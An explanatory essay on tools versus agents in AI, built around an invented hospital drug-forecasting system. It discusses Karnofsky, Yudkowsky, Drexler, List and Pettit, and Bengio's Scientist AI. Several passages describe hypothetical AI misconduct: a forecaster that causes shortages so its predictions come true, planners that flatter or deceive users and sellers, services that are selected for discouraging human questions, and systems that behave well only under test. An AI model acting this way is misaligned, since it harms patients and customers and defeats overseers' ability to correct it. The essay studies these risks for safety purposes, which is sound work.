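# Will advanced AI remain a tool, become an agent by accident, or be built as one?

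## What separates a tool from an agent, and what are the three scenarios?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they do on their own. A route planner suggests a road, and the motorist drives. A travel assistant given a user's credit card and told to arrange a holiday may search for flights, compare prices, pay, and rebook if the airline cancels. Researchers call the route planner a tool and the travel assistant an agent.

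A *tool* is an AI system that returns information or does a bounded task, while people choose the aims and take the consequential actions. An *agent* is an AI system that selects actions for their expected effect on a goal and can carry them out. *Agency* is the capacity to do this, and a system can have more or less of it.

The difference between a tool and an agent matters most for advanced AI, meaning systems that equal or surpass people at most intellectual work. Such systems might remain tools, they might come to pursue goals although nobody designed them to, or companies might deliberately build them to pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) observe that the leading AI companies are increasingly trying to build such agents.

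The contrast goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew it in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the passage, in which both kinds of program first calculate which action would score best on some measure. A tool then shows the calculation to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky believed that advanced AI could run as a tool and would be far safer that way.

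### One hospital, three systems

An invented example makes the three scenarios concrete. A hospital keeps running out of drugs and buys an AI system to help with purchasing.

As a tool, the system reads past dispensing records and forecasts how much of each drug the hospital will need next month. Pharmacists correct the forecast when they know something the records don't show, such as a flu outbreak or a new ward, and place the orders.

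As an unplanned agent, the system still only forecasts, but the pharmacists have come to trust it and order exactly the amount it predicts. Each month the supplier retrains it by trying out slightly different versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came closest to what the hospital then used. Suppose that patients need between 270 and 330 vials of a certain antibiotic each month, and that the hospital holds no reserve. A forecast of 300 misses whenever patients need fewer. A forecast of 200 never misses, because the pharmacists order 200 vials, the wards use them all, and the records show a use of 200. Retraining therefore favours the low forecast, which comes true because it causes a shortage. An unplanned agent is defined by behaving as though it were pursuing a goal that its designers did not specify, and here that goal is predictable consumption. Gwern makes the general point in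 *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that changing the world can make questions about it easier to answer.

If the system is built as an agent, the managers give it the goal of keeping drugs in stock and an account to spend from. It forecasts demand, picks suppliers, pays them, tracks deliveries and reorders when a lorry is late, so the pharmacists find the drugs already on the shelf.

### Agency as a matter of degree

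Many real products would fall between these cases. A purchasing system might fill in the order forms for a pharmacist to approve, or it might need approval only for spending above £500. Bengio and colleagues deal with this by splitting agency into three components, each of which a system can have to varying degrees.

*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, including learning, memory and reasoning. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, and they limit what it can bring about. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances. *Goal-directedness* means having preferences about outcomes. A chess program is goal-directed because it ranks winning above losing.

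The components can change independently. When the hospital's managers give the system a bank account, they increase its affordances but not its intelligence. The forecaster that causes shortages has no account and cannot order supplies, but it acts through pharmacists who follow its numbers. Such indirect affordances are easy to overlook. Bengio and colleagues point out that even an AI system running on an isolated computer has some, because it interacts with its operators.

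Goal-directedness is harder to pin down, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a model has to estimate the chance that a drug will run short in a given week, and shortages occur in 10% of comparable weeks. Ordinary training scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so its average score is highest if it answers 10%. If the developers count every shortage twice, the average score for an answer *p* becomes 0.2 × log *p* + 0.9 × log(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.2/1.1, or about 18%. Bengio and colleagues hold that the ordinary classifier has no goal, because its training objective follows from the observations alone, but that a classifier trained with double weight on one class has a preference, because somebody chose that weight arbitrarily and built it in.

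But the tilted model only exaggerates by a fixed rule; it does nothing to cause or avert shortages. A preference among answers is much weaker than an effort to bring something about, and the effort is what raises questions of control. Goal-directedness in this stronger sense is the degree to which a system's steering towards some outcome explains its behaviour. The forecaster that learned to cause shortages is goal-directed in this sense, within its narrow domain.

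Bengio and colleagues claim that people could lose control of a system only if it has all three components, so removing any one would remove most of that danger. They therefore propose a Scientist AI, a highly capable predictor with no goals of its own. Their argument concerns catastrophes, though, and a forecaster with little intelligence and few affordances can still do lesser harm, such as leaving a hospital ward without antibiotics.

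Other researchers define agency differently, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade systems by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, the ability to act directly on an environment, is close to affordances. Most people would take autonomy to mean acting without supervision, but *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) found many authors using an older textbook sense from Russell and Norvig, in which a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on what it has observed and learned. By that standard, a purchasing program with a large budget and fixed rules has less autonomy than the forecaster, which cannot spend money but whose behaviour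 comes from the results of its own past forecasts.

### Where a model's goals come from

Most general-purpose AI systems are built around a language model, a large network of adjustable numbers that takes in text and produces more text. Developers train it in stages, and the stages affect its goal-directedness differently.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, developers have the model repeatedly predict how passages from an enormous body of writing continue. After each attempt, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly so that the actual continuation would have received a higher probability. Because the writing already exists and no prediction can change it, Bengio and colleagues class a model that has had only this training as not goal-directed. It has learned what people tend to write, including what people with goals tend to write.

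*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely. The model produces an answer or takes an action, which is then scored by a human rater, a second model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check such as whether code runs. When a task takes many steps, training usually aims to maximise the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. This sum is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward ten steps later still counts for about 35% of an immediate one. The model can therefore learn to take an early action that earns nothing itself but makes later rewards possible, and setting up later success in this way is what people ordinarily mean by pursuing a goal. Developers typically make language models goal-directed through reinforcement learning from human ratings and through instruction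 tuning, which is further training on examples of how to respond to requests.

The monthly selection works much like reinforcement learning, though the hospital's supplier never intended to use it. The forecast changes the order, the order changes what the wards use, and that usage determines which version of the forecaster is kept. Pretraining on old text has no such loop.

### The model and the system around it

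A product built on a model also includes the software that connects the model to the world, the permissions the model holds and the people who check its work. A *scaffold* is ordinary software that calls a model repeatedly, stores the results and carries out actions. It can turn a text predictor into an agent by writing a goal and the latest observations into the model's input. The model then produces what a person with that goal would plausibly write next, such as an order for 40 boxes of insulin. The scaffold sends the order, adds the supplier's reply to the input and calls the model again. Bengio and colleagues point out that this works even with a model that has only been pretrained. They warn that a user could turn Scientist AI, the system they propose, into an agent the same way, deliberately or not.

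Karnofsky had made a similar point about Watson, IBM's question-answering program. On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it ran in what he called "agent mode" and spoke its answers, but it could just as well list its top candidate answers with a score for each and let a person choose.

So whether a model is an agent may depend on what it is connected to. The same language model can explain dosage tables to pharmacists in one product and spend the hospital's money in another. Conversely, a product that only displays forecasts looks like a tool, but it may contain a model that learned to steer outcomes during training.

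For the same reason, more than one of the three scenarios can hold at once. A single hospital could run a tool in its pharmacy and a built agent in its purchasing office. The built agent could also contain an unplanned one, for example if it relies on a separate forecaster that the supplier selects by its record. The managers have specified the goal of full shelves, but selection pushes the forecaster towards low, self-confirming numbers, which works against that goal. A system can also change category when staff stop checking its output or an engineer gives it one more permission. In an economy with millions of AI systems, the question is what proportion are tools or agents, and which systems hold the most power.

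### Two ways to recognise an agent

Philosophers offer two ways to tell whether a system is an agent, which is preferably done before the system is deployed.

One way to tell an agent from a tool is to look at its inner structure. In what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls the standard theory, something is an intentional action if the right mental states caused it in the right way. For example, a pharmacist reorders insulin because she wants the shelf full, believes it is nearly empty and intends to restock it. Most philosophers who hold this theory are realists, meaning they think we can correctly ascribe beliefs and desires only to something that really has internal states with the corresponding content. For AI, the test is whether the model contains a representation of how things are, a ranking of how they might be, and a process that uses both to make plans.

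The other answer is based on prediction. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) describes a strategy that people routinely use on each other. They treat something as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. For Dennett, any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". The strategy works on a chess computer, which can be expected not to take a knight if doing so loses a rook. Dennett excludes a lectern because supposing that it wants to stay where it is yields no new predictions. Observers can choose whether to use the strategy, but he holds that whether it succeeds is a matter of fact, so agency does not depend merely on the observer.

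MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a formula in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). It measures how well one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it maximises a given quantity. For the goal of reaching the cheese in a maze, a mouse that wanders at random scores lowest and a mouse that always takes the single best turn scores highest.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. If every path in the maze leads to the same end, a wandering mouse looks the same as one pursuing a goal. Nor is it clear whether the mouse wants this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With a second mouse, each has to guess what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. They conclude that a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. This is a strong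 objection to reading off an AI system's exact goal, but a weaker one to answering coarse questions. For example, to check whether the hospital's forecaster pulls consumption towards its own forecasts, pharmacists could ignore the forecasts for a few months and see whether the accuracy disappears.

The two approaches have different consequences for testing before release. A predictive test needs behaviour to predict, in the right circumstances. If the hospital tries the forecaster on last year's records, a forecast of 200 vials when 300 were used will look like incompetence, because the forecast cannot change what was ordered or used last year. Only a trial in which the hospital bases its orders on the forecasts would reveal the pattern. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) raises a more troubling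 difficulty, which is that a system with unintended goals might behave well during a test when good behaviour serves those goals.

Inspecting a model's inner structure could in principle avoid both problems, provided that researchers can find goals there. Arghal and colleagues tried a simple case, in which an open language model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved through small mazes to a marked square, one step at a time, with the whole map in view. Rotating or mirroring the maze did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that the task was guiding it rather than the layout. When they added a useless key to the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The moves alone do not show whether the model had acquired a second goal or was merely distracted.

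The researchers also trained probes, small programs for extracting information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the target, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves broadly fitted both. This is real evidence that something like belief and planning can be found inside a language model. But the researchers had set the goal themselves and knew what to look for. A hospital worried about an unplanned agent would be looking for a goal that nobody had written down. For now, it would learn more by asking the supplier whether the forecasts influence the records used to judge the forecaster.

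## Could a collection of tools do everything an agent can?

If tools could do everything people want from agents, society could have most of the benefits of advanced AI without letting it act on its own. Karnofsky defended this idea in 2012, arguing that a single, very capable program could display its conclusions without acting on them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that a large collection of task-specific systems could together do anything a general agent could.

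### Karnofsky's map program

Karnofsky modelled his idea of a tool on Google Maps, which scores possible routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* concedes that the program could be described as maximising some quantity, because any set of actions could be. But nothing in the program depends on whether the driver accepts the route, so nothing in it favours misleading anyone.

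Karnofsky distinguished this kind of tool from an *oracle*, which in the discussions he had read was an AI with its own goals whose builders confine it to answering questions. An oracle might try to escape its confinement, but a tool in his sense has no goal that escaping would serve.

He thought this ought to be the "default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Practically all software could already run as a tool, and it kept overtaking people in new fields while running that way. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. If so, a programmer could write the code that lists and scores actions and leave out the code that carries them out.

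Critics told Karnofsky that advanced AI would have to rewrite its own code and would become an agent in the process. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others said that a tool needs data to score its options, and that gathering data is itself a form of action. Karnofsky's tool would work with the data it was given and report what further data would help. Its owners could later let it collect some data itself, one field at a time, after checking that this worked as intended.

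He had less to say against the prediction that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security against such people. The prediction doesn't refute his technical claim, but it means people might build agents even if tools were good enough.

### Is a safe planner any easier to build?

In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, doubted that most software works by making suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without the user's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He argued that people notice the small part of software that interacts with them and overestimate how typical it is. This is a fair correction, but engineers narrowly specified most of these actions in advance,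 and a stability control system is much closer to a tool than to a travel assistant with a credit card.

Karnofsky had sketched a planning program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome by the user's wishes and reports the highest-scoring action. Yudkowsky's main objection was that the sketch did not explain how the program would understand what the user wants, predict consequences, search for plans or explain its chosen plan to the user.

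The search is hard because no program can check every possible action in a realistic problem. Yudkowsky's example was the Rubik's Cube. Counting the moves in a given solution is easy, but mathematicians needed 15 years to prove that some positions take at least 20 moves, and 15 more to produce a program that solves any position in 20 or fewer. On harder problems, a planner would return whichever good answer its search happened to reach, so its advice would depend on how it searched as well as on the user's goal. To beat the best human solutions, it would also have to do original research and write new programs, as the people who worked on the cube did.

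A plan may also be hard to explain. A planner might output the claim that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might have no way to check it. One fix is to score plans partly on how well the user understands them, but then the program is also optimising the user's beliefs. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and ends their own life, which eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the prediction accurate. If the score ignores accuracy and counts only the final outcome, the program may give the patient a false answer because believing it leads to a higher-scoring outcome.

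Yudkowsky accepted that a planner of this kind might be the best design. But he denied that it would let anyone skip the hard part, because somebody would still have to turn the English phrase "just make suggestions" into mathematics.

Drexler supplies some of that mathematics. Suppose one purchasing plan would save a hospital £100,000, and managers who read an honest description of it have a 50% chance of accepting. Another would save £80,000, but a flattering description gives it a 90% chance. A system scored on the savings it brings about will choose the second plan, because its expected saving is 0.9 × £80,000 = £72,000, against £50,000 for the first. Drexler would instead score advice on what would happen *if the client followed it*. The first plan then scores higher, at £100,000 against £80,000, and flattery can't raise a plan's score because the chance of acceptance no longer counts.

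This removes one motive for manipulation but leaves others. The wording of a plan can still affect how people carry it out. A supplier that learns from results will also see them only at hospitals that took its advice, so advice that appeals mainly to well-run hospitals will look better than it is. The supplier also has to be willing to offer the honest version, and Drexler expects that where developers compete for users, the most popular systems may be the ones whose advice is most seductive.

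Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that even if all of a tool's advice were honest, the best plan it can find will often use the AI itself as an actor. Suppose the hospital's managers ask their planning tool how to prevent shortages, and it compares a plan in which pharmacists review the orders every morning with one in which the program places orders itself, at any hour. If the program is faster than the pharmacists and makes fewer mistakes, an accurate ranking puts the second plan first, so the tool recommends that it place the orders itself.

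Karnofsky could answer that the managers can read the recommendation and decline it. They could also rule out plans that give the program control, but such a rule is hard to write. A plan might leave every action to the staff but have them ask the program for instructions every ten minutes, which would in effect still give it control. People also don't always want to decline. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, the post that contained Karnofsky's critique, said that office automation usually starts with a program that answers a question, and once it does so reliably, people give it the power to act with as little human input as possible. One person's habits with simple scripts are thin evidence about advanced AI, but they show how a tool can become an agent through a series of small, convenient steps, without the tool having to recommend anything.

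### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years after the critique, Karnofsky gave the distinction less weight, for reasons partly about experts and partly about technology. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, recalls wondering why so few AI specialists shared the Singularity Institute's worries. He had guessed that they had a good reason they weren't bothering to state, and the difference between tools and agents seemed likely to be it.

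Then the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of AI that far surpasses people, and it was received much more warmly than Karnofsky had predicted. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky reports that he saw no AI researcher respond to the book with anything like his tool argument. He concluded that specialists had kept quiet because the subject didn't interest them, and that no field had the relevant expertise.

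This is weak evidence about whether tools would work, since an argument can be sound even if no expert has thought of it. His technical reason is stronger. He had come to think that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. It also seemed to him extremely hard to see how systems trained with it, or with deep learning (the training of large layered networks), reach their answers. His original argument had assumed that a programmer could separate the scoring from the acting and show the user the scores. With a trained network, the programmer can still withhold the power to act, but may have no readable reasoning to show. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation for which Karnofsky wrote the account, was by then funding work on AI risk, but he still thought that tools had some potential. He only saw a greater risk than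 before that the approach would prove infeasible.

Karnofsky later went further in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, writing that systems trained by trial and error on ever more ambitious tasks "seem best modeled as having 'aims'". He imagined an assistant with a web browser and limited access to a bank account, whose user asks for a great television at a great price. The assistant might compare shops, but it might also bargain with sellers or deceive them, because doing so could also help it get the television. Karnofsky assumes that developers push hard for autonomy and take no special precautions, so his forecast leaves open whether a more careful developer could build a tool that was nearly as useful.

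### Drexler's AI services

Drexler starts from what people want AI to do, such as drive a car, prove a theorem or design a spacecraft, and observes that none of these jobs requires every skill. In his proposal, a society's AI would be general because it could produce a new skill whenever somebody needed one. He calls this *comprehensive AI services*, and intends "comprehensive" to cover as much as the "general" in AGI. The proposal does not depend on readable scores or on a single brilliant planner.

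A typical service does a bounded task. It takes an input, uses a limited amount of time and computing power, returns an output and stops. Drexler's favourite case is translation, in which a program turns one string of text into another. To do this superbly, the program would need a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, history, psychology and sport, because people write about all of them. Even with that knowledge, it would still only translate. Systems were already absorbing broad knowledge of this kind when Drexler wrote. Google had trained translators on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and one network could translate between 12 pairs of languages with no more adjustable numbers than the version that handled a single pair.

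Drexler argues that training a program for a task tends to remove computation that doesn't help with that task. If a translation program spends computation on planning for next week, today's translation is slower and no better, so a developer who trains hard for speed and quality will tend to remove that planning. For the same reason, he doesn't expect a translation program that understands psychology to use it to manipulate its readers.

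Drexler also draws support from Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which states that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite the thesis as a warning that a brilliant machine could have terrible goals, but Drexler points out that it equally allows for a brilliant machine whose only task is to work on a single paragraph. Such a machine would have little use for money, copies of itself or protection against being switched off, because these help mainly with long-term goals.

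The argument is convincing for translation, where each sentence is scored against a text that the program cannot alter. It is weaker when the score depends on later events. Like the translation program, the hospital's forecaster does a small, repetitive task that ends when it delivers a number, yet monthly selection favoured the version that caused shortages. Drexler leaves open how many kinds of work resemble translation.

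In Drexler's account, new services come from an automated version of ordinary research and development. Earlier writers had often imagined instead an AI that makes itself more intelligent by rewriting its own code. Building an AI system involves interpreting what a client asks for, proposing a design, training it, testing it, watching it in use and upgrading it. People do these tasks, so if AI can eventually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too. One service then builds another, and each stays fixed while it is in use. Progress could become extremely fast without any program that modifies itself. Engineers could intervene at many points by limiting the data a component receives, testing it separately, or having a rival system look for faults in its proposals.

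Drexler describes how a collection of tools could do engineering design, which seems to need an agent because it takes planning, a detailed model of the world and long conversations with people. One service discusses the project with the client, and another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications. A third generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the specifications. Designs that pass screening go forward for comparison and possible use. Consulting the client takes time, but it is how the designers find out what to build, so Drexler counts human oversight as part of the product.

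He also expects people to keep control of the biggest decisions. Control will pass to machines in areas like missile defence or high-frequency trading, where the faster side wins. But governments revise a nuclear strategy over years or decades, even though the strategy may call for an immediate response to an attack. An AI system that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options, so leaders would have little reason to give up their authority.

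Drexler still expects agents, and he counts self-driving cars and other agents with limited jobs among his services. He also thinks that people will probably build general agents unless somebody prevents it, and that advanced services will make them easier to build. But he claims that general agents would add little of value, and would arrive in a world that already had very capable services that could be used to contain them.

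Drexler has kept to this position since language models became widespread. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 Years*, written four years after the original report, he judged single powerful agents "strictly riskier and more difficult" to develop than equally capable systems made of task-focused ones. His essay series *AI Prospects*, whose outline he updated in June 2025, treats general intelligence as a set of capabilities that people can extend. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of the series, he writes, "Intelligence is a resource, not an entity." *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to the essays, identifies a deep rejection of anthropomorphism as central to his thinking.

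*Orchestrating Intelligence* describes newer products in which one model directs a set of specialised agents. Drexler takes this as support for his view, because even the generalist now has a specialised role as coordinator. But in the 2019 design example, a person discussed the goals and chose among the results, and a coordinating model can take over much of that work.

How easily this can happen depends on how hard agency is to add. *Agenty AGI How Tempting* (2022), a blog post, weighs Drexler's view against the temptation to build systems with broader goals. It discusses a commenter's maxim that "the smart part is not the agent-y part". On this view, intelligence is hard to build, and agency is separate and easier. Anyone who wanted to leave agency out would then give up little capability, but anyone else could easily add it back.

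### When many tools make one agent

Suppose the hospital uses a scaffold to connect its forecaster to a program that compares suppliers and another that writes orders. Each program does a bounded task, but the combination might still be an agent.

Drexler denies that a collection of tools has to be treated as a single agent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's preferences meet a few consistency conditions, their choices will maximise the expected value of some *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number. Some people had inferred from this that a system built from rational parts would behave as one rational whole. Drexler replies that the parts meet these conditions too easily for that to follow. A program that never does anything meets them, and so does a program that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could contradict the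 first.

But the system as a whole may not meet those conditions. Its parts can compete, or one part may exist to criticise another, and there is no standard way to add their utilities together. A client can also consult one part and bypass the rest, which is impossible with a single agent.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examined the same question for committees, companies and states in *Group Agency* (2011). They count something as an agent if it has a view of how things are, has motives about how things should be, and can act on both. A group can fail to form a coherent view even when each member's views are consistent. For example, three checking programs might vote on whether to order from a new supplier, under a rule that the hospital should order if, and only if, stock is low and the supplier is reliable.

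| | Is stock low? | Is the supplier reliable? | Should the hospital order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checker B | Yes | No | No |
| Checker C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each checker follows the rule, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A collection that works by simple majority has no coherent view to act on, which is Drexler's point. An engineer could fix this with one line of code that takes the majority view on each condition and derives the decision from those views. The system would then place the order, even though two of the three checkers had voted against it. List and Pettit conclude that when a group reasons this way, one cannot infer its judgement on a question from its members' judgements on that question. That gives a reason to treat the group as an agent in its own right.

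The two positions are compatible because a collection of tools need not be an agent, as Drexler shows, but can become one, as List and Pettit show. The three checkers lacked a single record of the goal and past results, and a way to settle disagreements between components. A scaffold can supply both.

Whether a particular collection has reached that point is partly an empirical question, and Dennett's strategy of prediction suggests a test. The hospital could close its account with the usual wholesaler without telling any of the programs. A simple chain of tools would stop and report an error. If drugs started to arrive from a different wholesaler, someone who assumed the system was trying to keep the shelves full would have predicted this better than someone who assumed each program would repeat its usual step.

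In that example an engineer connected the parts on purpose. Agency can also arise from unplanned interactions, because simple parts that follow local rules may together steer towards an outcome that none of them represents. Drexler regards unintended agent-like behaviour among linked services as a real concern, because evolution produced powerful agents, including humans, from much simpler cognitive systems. He calls for research on when such behaviour occurs.

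A marketplace for services could make a collection of tools behave like an agent. Imagine a program that sends a hospital's requests to whichever combination of services has drawn the fewest complaints. One combination happens to word its reports in a way that discourages pharmacists from asking questions, so it draws fewer complaints and gets more work. Variants that discourage questions more effectively get more work still. After some years, the surviving combinations would be very good at keeping people from interfering. An engineer who inspected the components one by one might find nothing wrong, since none of them would contain the goal of avoiding interference.

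Drexler's safeguards help only partly here. He recommends using many different systems, giving each only the information its task requires, and adding critics, any one of which could expose a false answer. He also notes that a fixed program cannot negotiate with others or adapt to their purposes. These are good defences against components that conspire, but the services in the marketplace never communicate with one another. A fixed program can still win more work if the rules happen to favour it, so an engineer would have to examine what the marketplace rewards.

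### Bounded tasks and human choice

In principle, separate programs could do all the forecasting, planning and ordering that an agent does. Someone or something must still decide which task comes next and act on the results. If software does this too, the collection is an agent, even if each program in it is limited. The case for tools therefore depends on whether people can do this work well enough to keep the collection useful.

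Part of the disagreement is about how much valuable work can be divided into tasks that somebody specifies in advance. Translation can, and so can much of engineering. Keeping a hospital supplied mostly can too, but if a flood closes a factory that nobody had thought to monitor, someone has to realise that the flood matters and specify a new task. In Drexler's scheme a person would do this, with help from services that watch for trouble.

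Other work has no natural end. Drexler considers agents that try to make as much money as possible a particularly difficult problem. An owner who wants unlimited profit without supervising the work is asking for more than a bounded service, and dividing the job into bounded tasks would not help unless something kept assigning them. How many owners will want this and how much they would gain are largely economic questions.

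The disagreement is also about what it takes for a person to be in charge. Drexler suggests that a leader who is short of time could scan a menu of excellent options and make "a quick, gut choice". Suppose an AI system has narrowed a million possible plans to five. Choosing one plan from a million takes log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits of information, while choosing one from five takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. By that measure, the leader has made about 12% of the selection and the system has made the rest.

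The leader can still reject all five plans, which is a valuable power, but only if the leader has the time and knowledge to see that the plans are bad. A hospital could find out whether its own staff have that time and knowledge by counting how often pharmacists change an order, and by occasionally inserting a wrong order to see whether anyone catches it.

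## Can a model be trained to predict without acquiring goals?

People can supervise a tool only if its answers are honest, but a forecaster that caused shortages to make its predictions come true would pass many of a hospital's checks. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants to build a predictor that is very unlikely to learn to do this. He thinks models acquire unintended goals because they are trained to imitate people and then rewarded for pleasing them. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop this predictor, which he calls Scientist AI.

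The proposal that Bengio and colleagues had published earlier that year combined a *world model*, which generates theories to explain the data, with an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design mathematically as a three-stage process. Software first rewrites the training material. A model called the *Predictor* then learns to assign probabilities to statements, and a final layer of software selects which of its answers to release.

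### Turning text into evidence

An ordinary language model given the opening of a plea not to be switched off will write the rest, and it may acquire the drive behind the plea. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to explain the plea instead. In a step they call *contextualization*, software rewrites every source as a statement that is either true or false, and marks it as a direct observation or as something that somebody said.

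Direct observations include measurements, the results of computations and mathematical proofs. Almost everything else becomes a record that a named source said something at a certain time. If a wholesaler emails the hospital that insulin will arrive on Tuesday, the record reads "the wholesaler wrote on 3 March that insulin will arrive on Tuesday", which is true even if the insulin never arrives. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company's statement that its product is safe. The record is evidence that the company made the claim, but leaves open whether the claim is true.

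The Predictor still has to learn about insulin as well as about emails. So whenever a source makes a claim, training considers, as one possible explanation, that the source made the claim because it is true. The wholesaler may have written because the insulin is on its way, or to calm an anxious customer. If the insulin is on its way, that also explains the courier's tracking notice and the invoice. Bengio and colleagues expect theories built on such facts to prevail because these theories explain many records at once.

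Where nearly all the evidence is testimony, though, the model might interpret "the insulin will arrive" as "a well-informed person would say the insulin will arrive". Bengio and colleagues expect translations, contradictions and measurements to pin down the intended meaning, but they class this as an assumption to test. They also specify what contextualization must achieve without giving a finished algorithm for it. The software that does the rewriting will have to sort an enormous amount of text, and if it regularly mislabels one kind of claim as an observation, the Predictor will learn claims of that kind as facts.

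### Weighing the theories

The Predictor's target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probabilities that result from combining initial expectations with all the evidence. Suppose the records show that a hospital used 200 vials of an antibiotic last month and had none left at the end. Patients may have needed exactly 200 vials, or they may have needed more and the hospital ran out. Say the first theory starts with a probability of 90% but gives only a 1% chance of such records, while the second starts with 10% and gives a 36% chance. Multiplying the two figures for each theory gives 0.009 and 0.036. The second product is four times the first, so the probability that the hospital ran out is now 80%.

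The forecast for next month's demand averages the predictions of both theories, weighted by their probabilities. If the chance that patients will need more than 250 vials is 20% on the first theory and 90% on the second, the overall chance is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 90%, or 76%. Averaging matters for safety because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, ordinary training may settle on just one of several theories that fit the data equally well, and so confidently overlook another on which an action is dangerous.

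In the 2025 proposal, simpler theories start with higher probabilities, because each additional bit of information needed to write a theory down halves its starting probability.

No computer could do this calculation exactly, because there are far too many theories to sum over, so the Predictor is a neural network that approximates the result. It is trained using a *loss*, a measure of how far its answers are from the posterior, which is zero only if they match on every question. For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system averages over several chains of reasoning. Users can also read these chains.

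Such a Predictor can still be wrong, but Bengio and colleagues call it *honest* because its answers depend on its starting assumptions and the evidence, and never on the effects those answers would have.

### Deciding what to release

In the third stage, a scaffold passes questions to the Predictor and screens its answers. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a harm the designers named in advance, both if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the risk too much, the scaffold withholds it.

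The comparison uses *log-odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the harm. Suppose the chance of a serious shortage is 1% if the system releases no forecast and 2% if it releases a particular one. The log-odds then rise by 0.7, from about −4.6 to −3.9. If the designers have limited the rise to 0.5, the scaffold withholds the forecast and the pharmacists order from their own records. A forecast of 200 vials, sent to pharmacists who will order exactly 200, should fail this check by a wide margin if the Predictor has learned how they behave.

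Designers do not have to word a safety rule perfectly, because the check in the 2025 proposal can block an action that would break the rule on even one plausible reading. For instance, a rule that patients must not go without treatment might be read to cover treatment that starts a day late. But the check assumes that giving no forecast is the cautious choice. During an outbreak, a hospital that relied on the forecasts could suffer more from a missing forecast than from a poor one.

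### Training that ignores consequences

A check like this is only as reliable as its harm estimates, and a Predictor with a goal of its own might learn to underestimate harm. The main protection is *consequence-invariant training*, in which the real-world effects of a model's deployed answers never influence which model developers select. This rules out rewarding a model for answers that users like. It also rules out a practice that many developers would consider ordinary quality control.

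Suppose the hospital's supplier has two versions of its forecaster. Version A did better on last year's records, and version B made smaller errors during three months of live use. The supplier has to choose A, because B's errors may have been smaller only because its forecasts shaped what the hospital ordered. Even a well-meaning supplier must not keep a version because hospitals using it had fewer shortages, since selecting models by the results of live use, even good results, would favour models that steer events.

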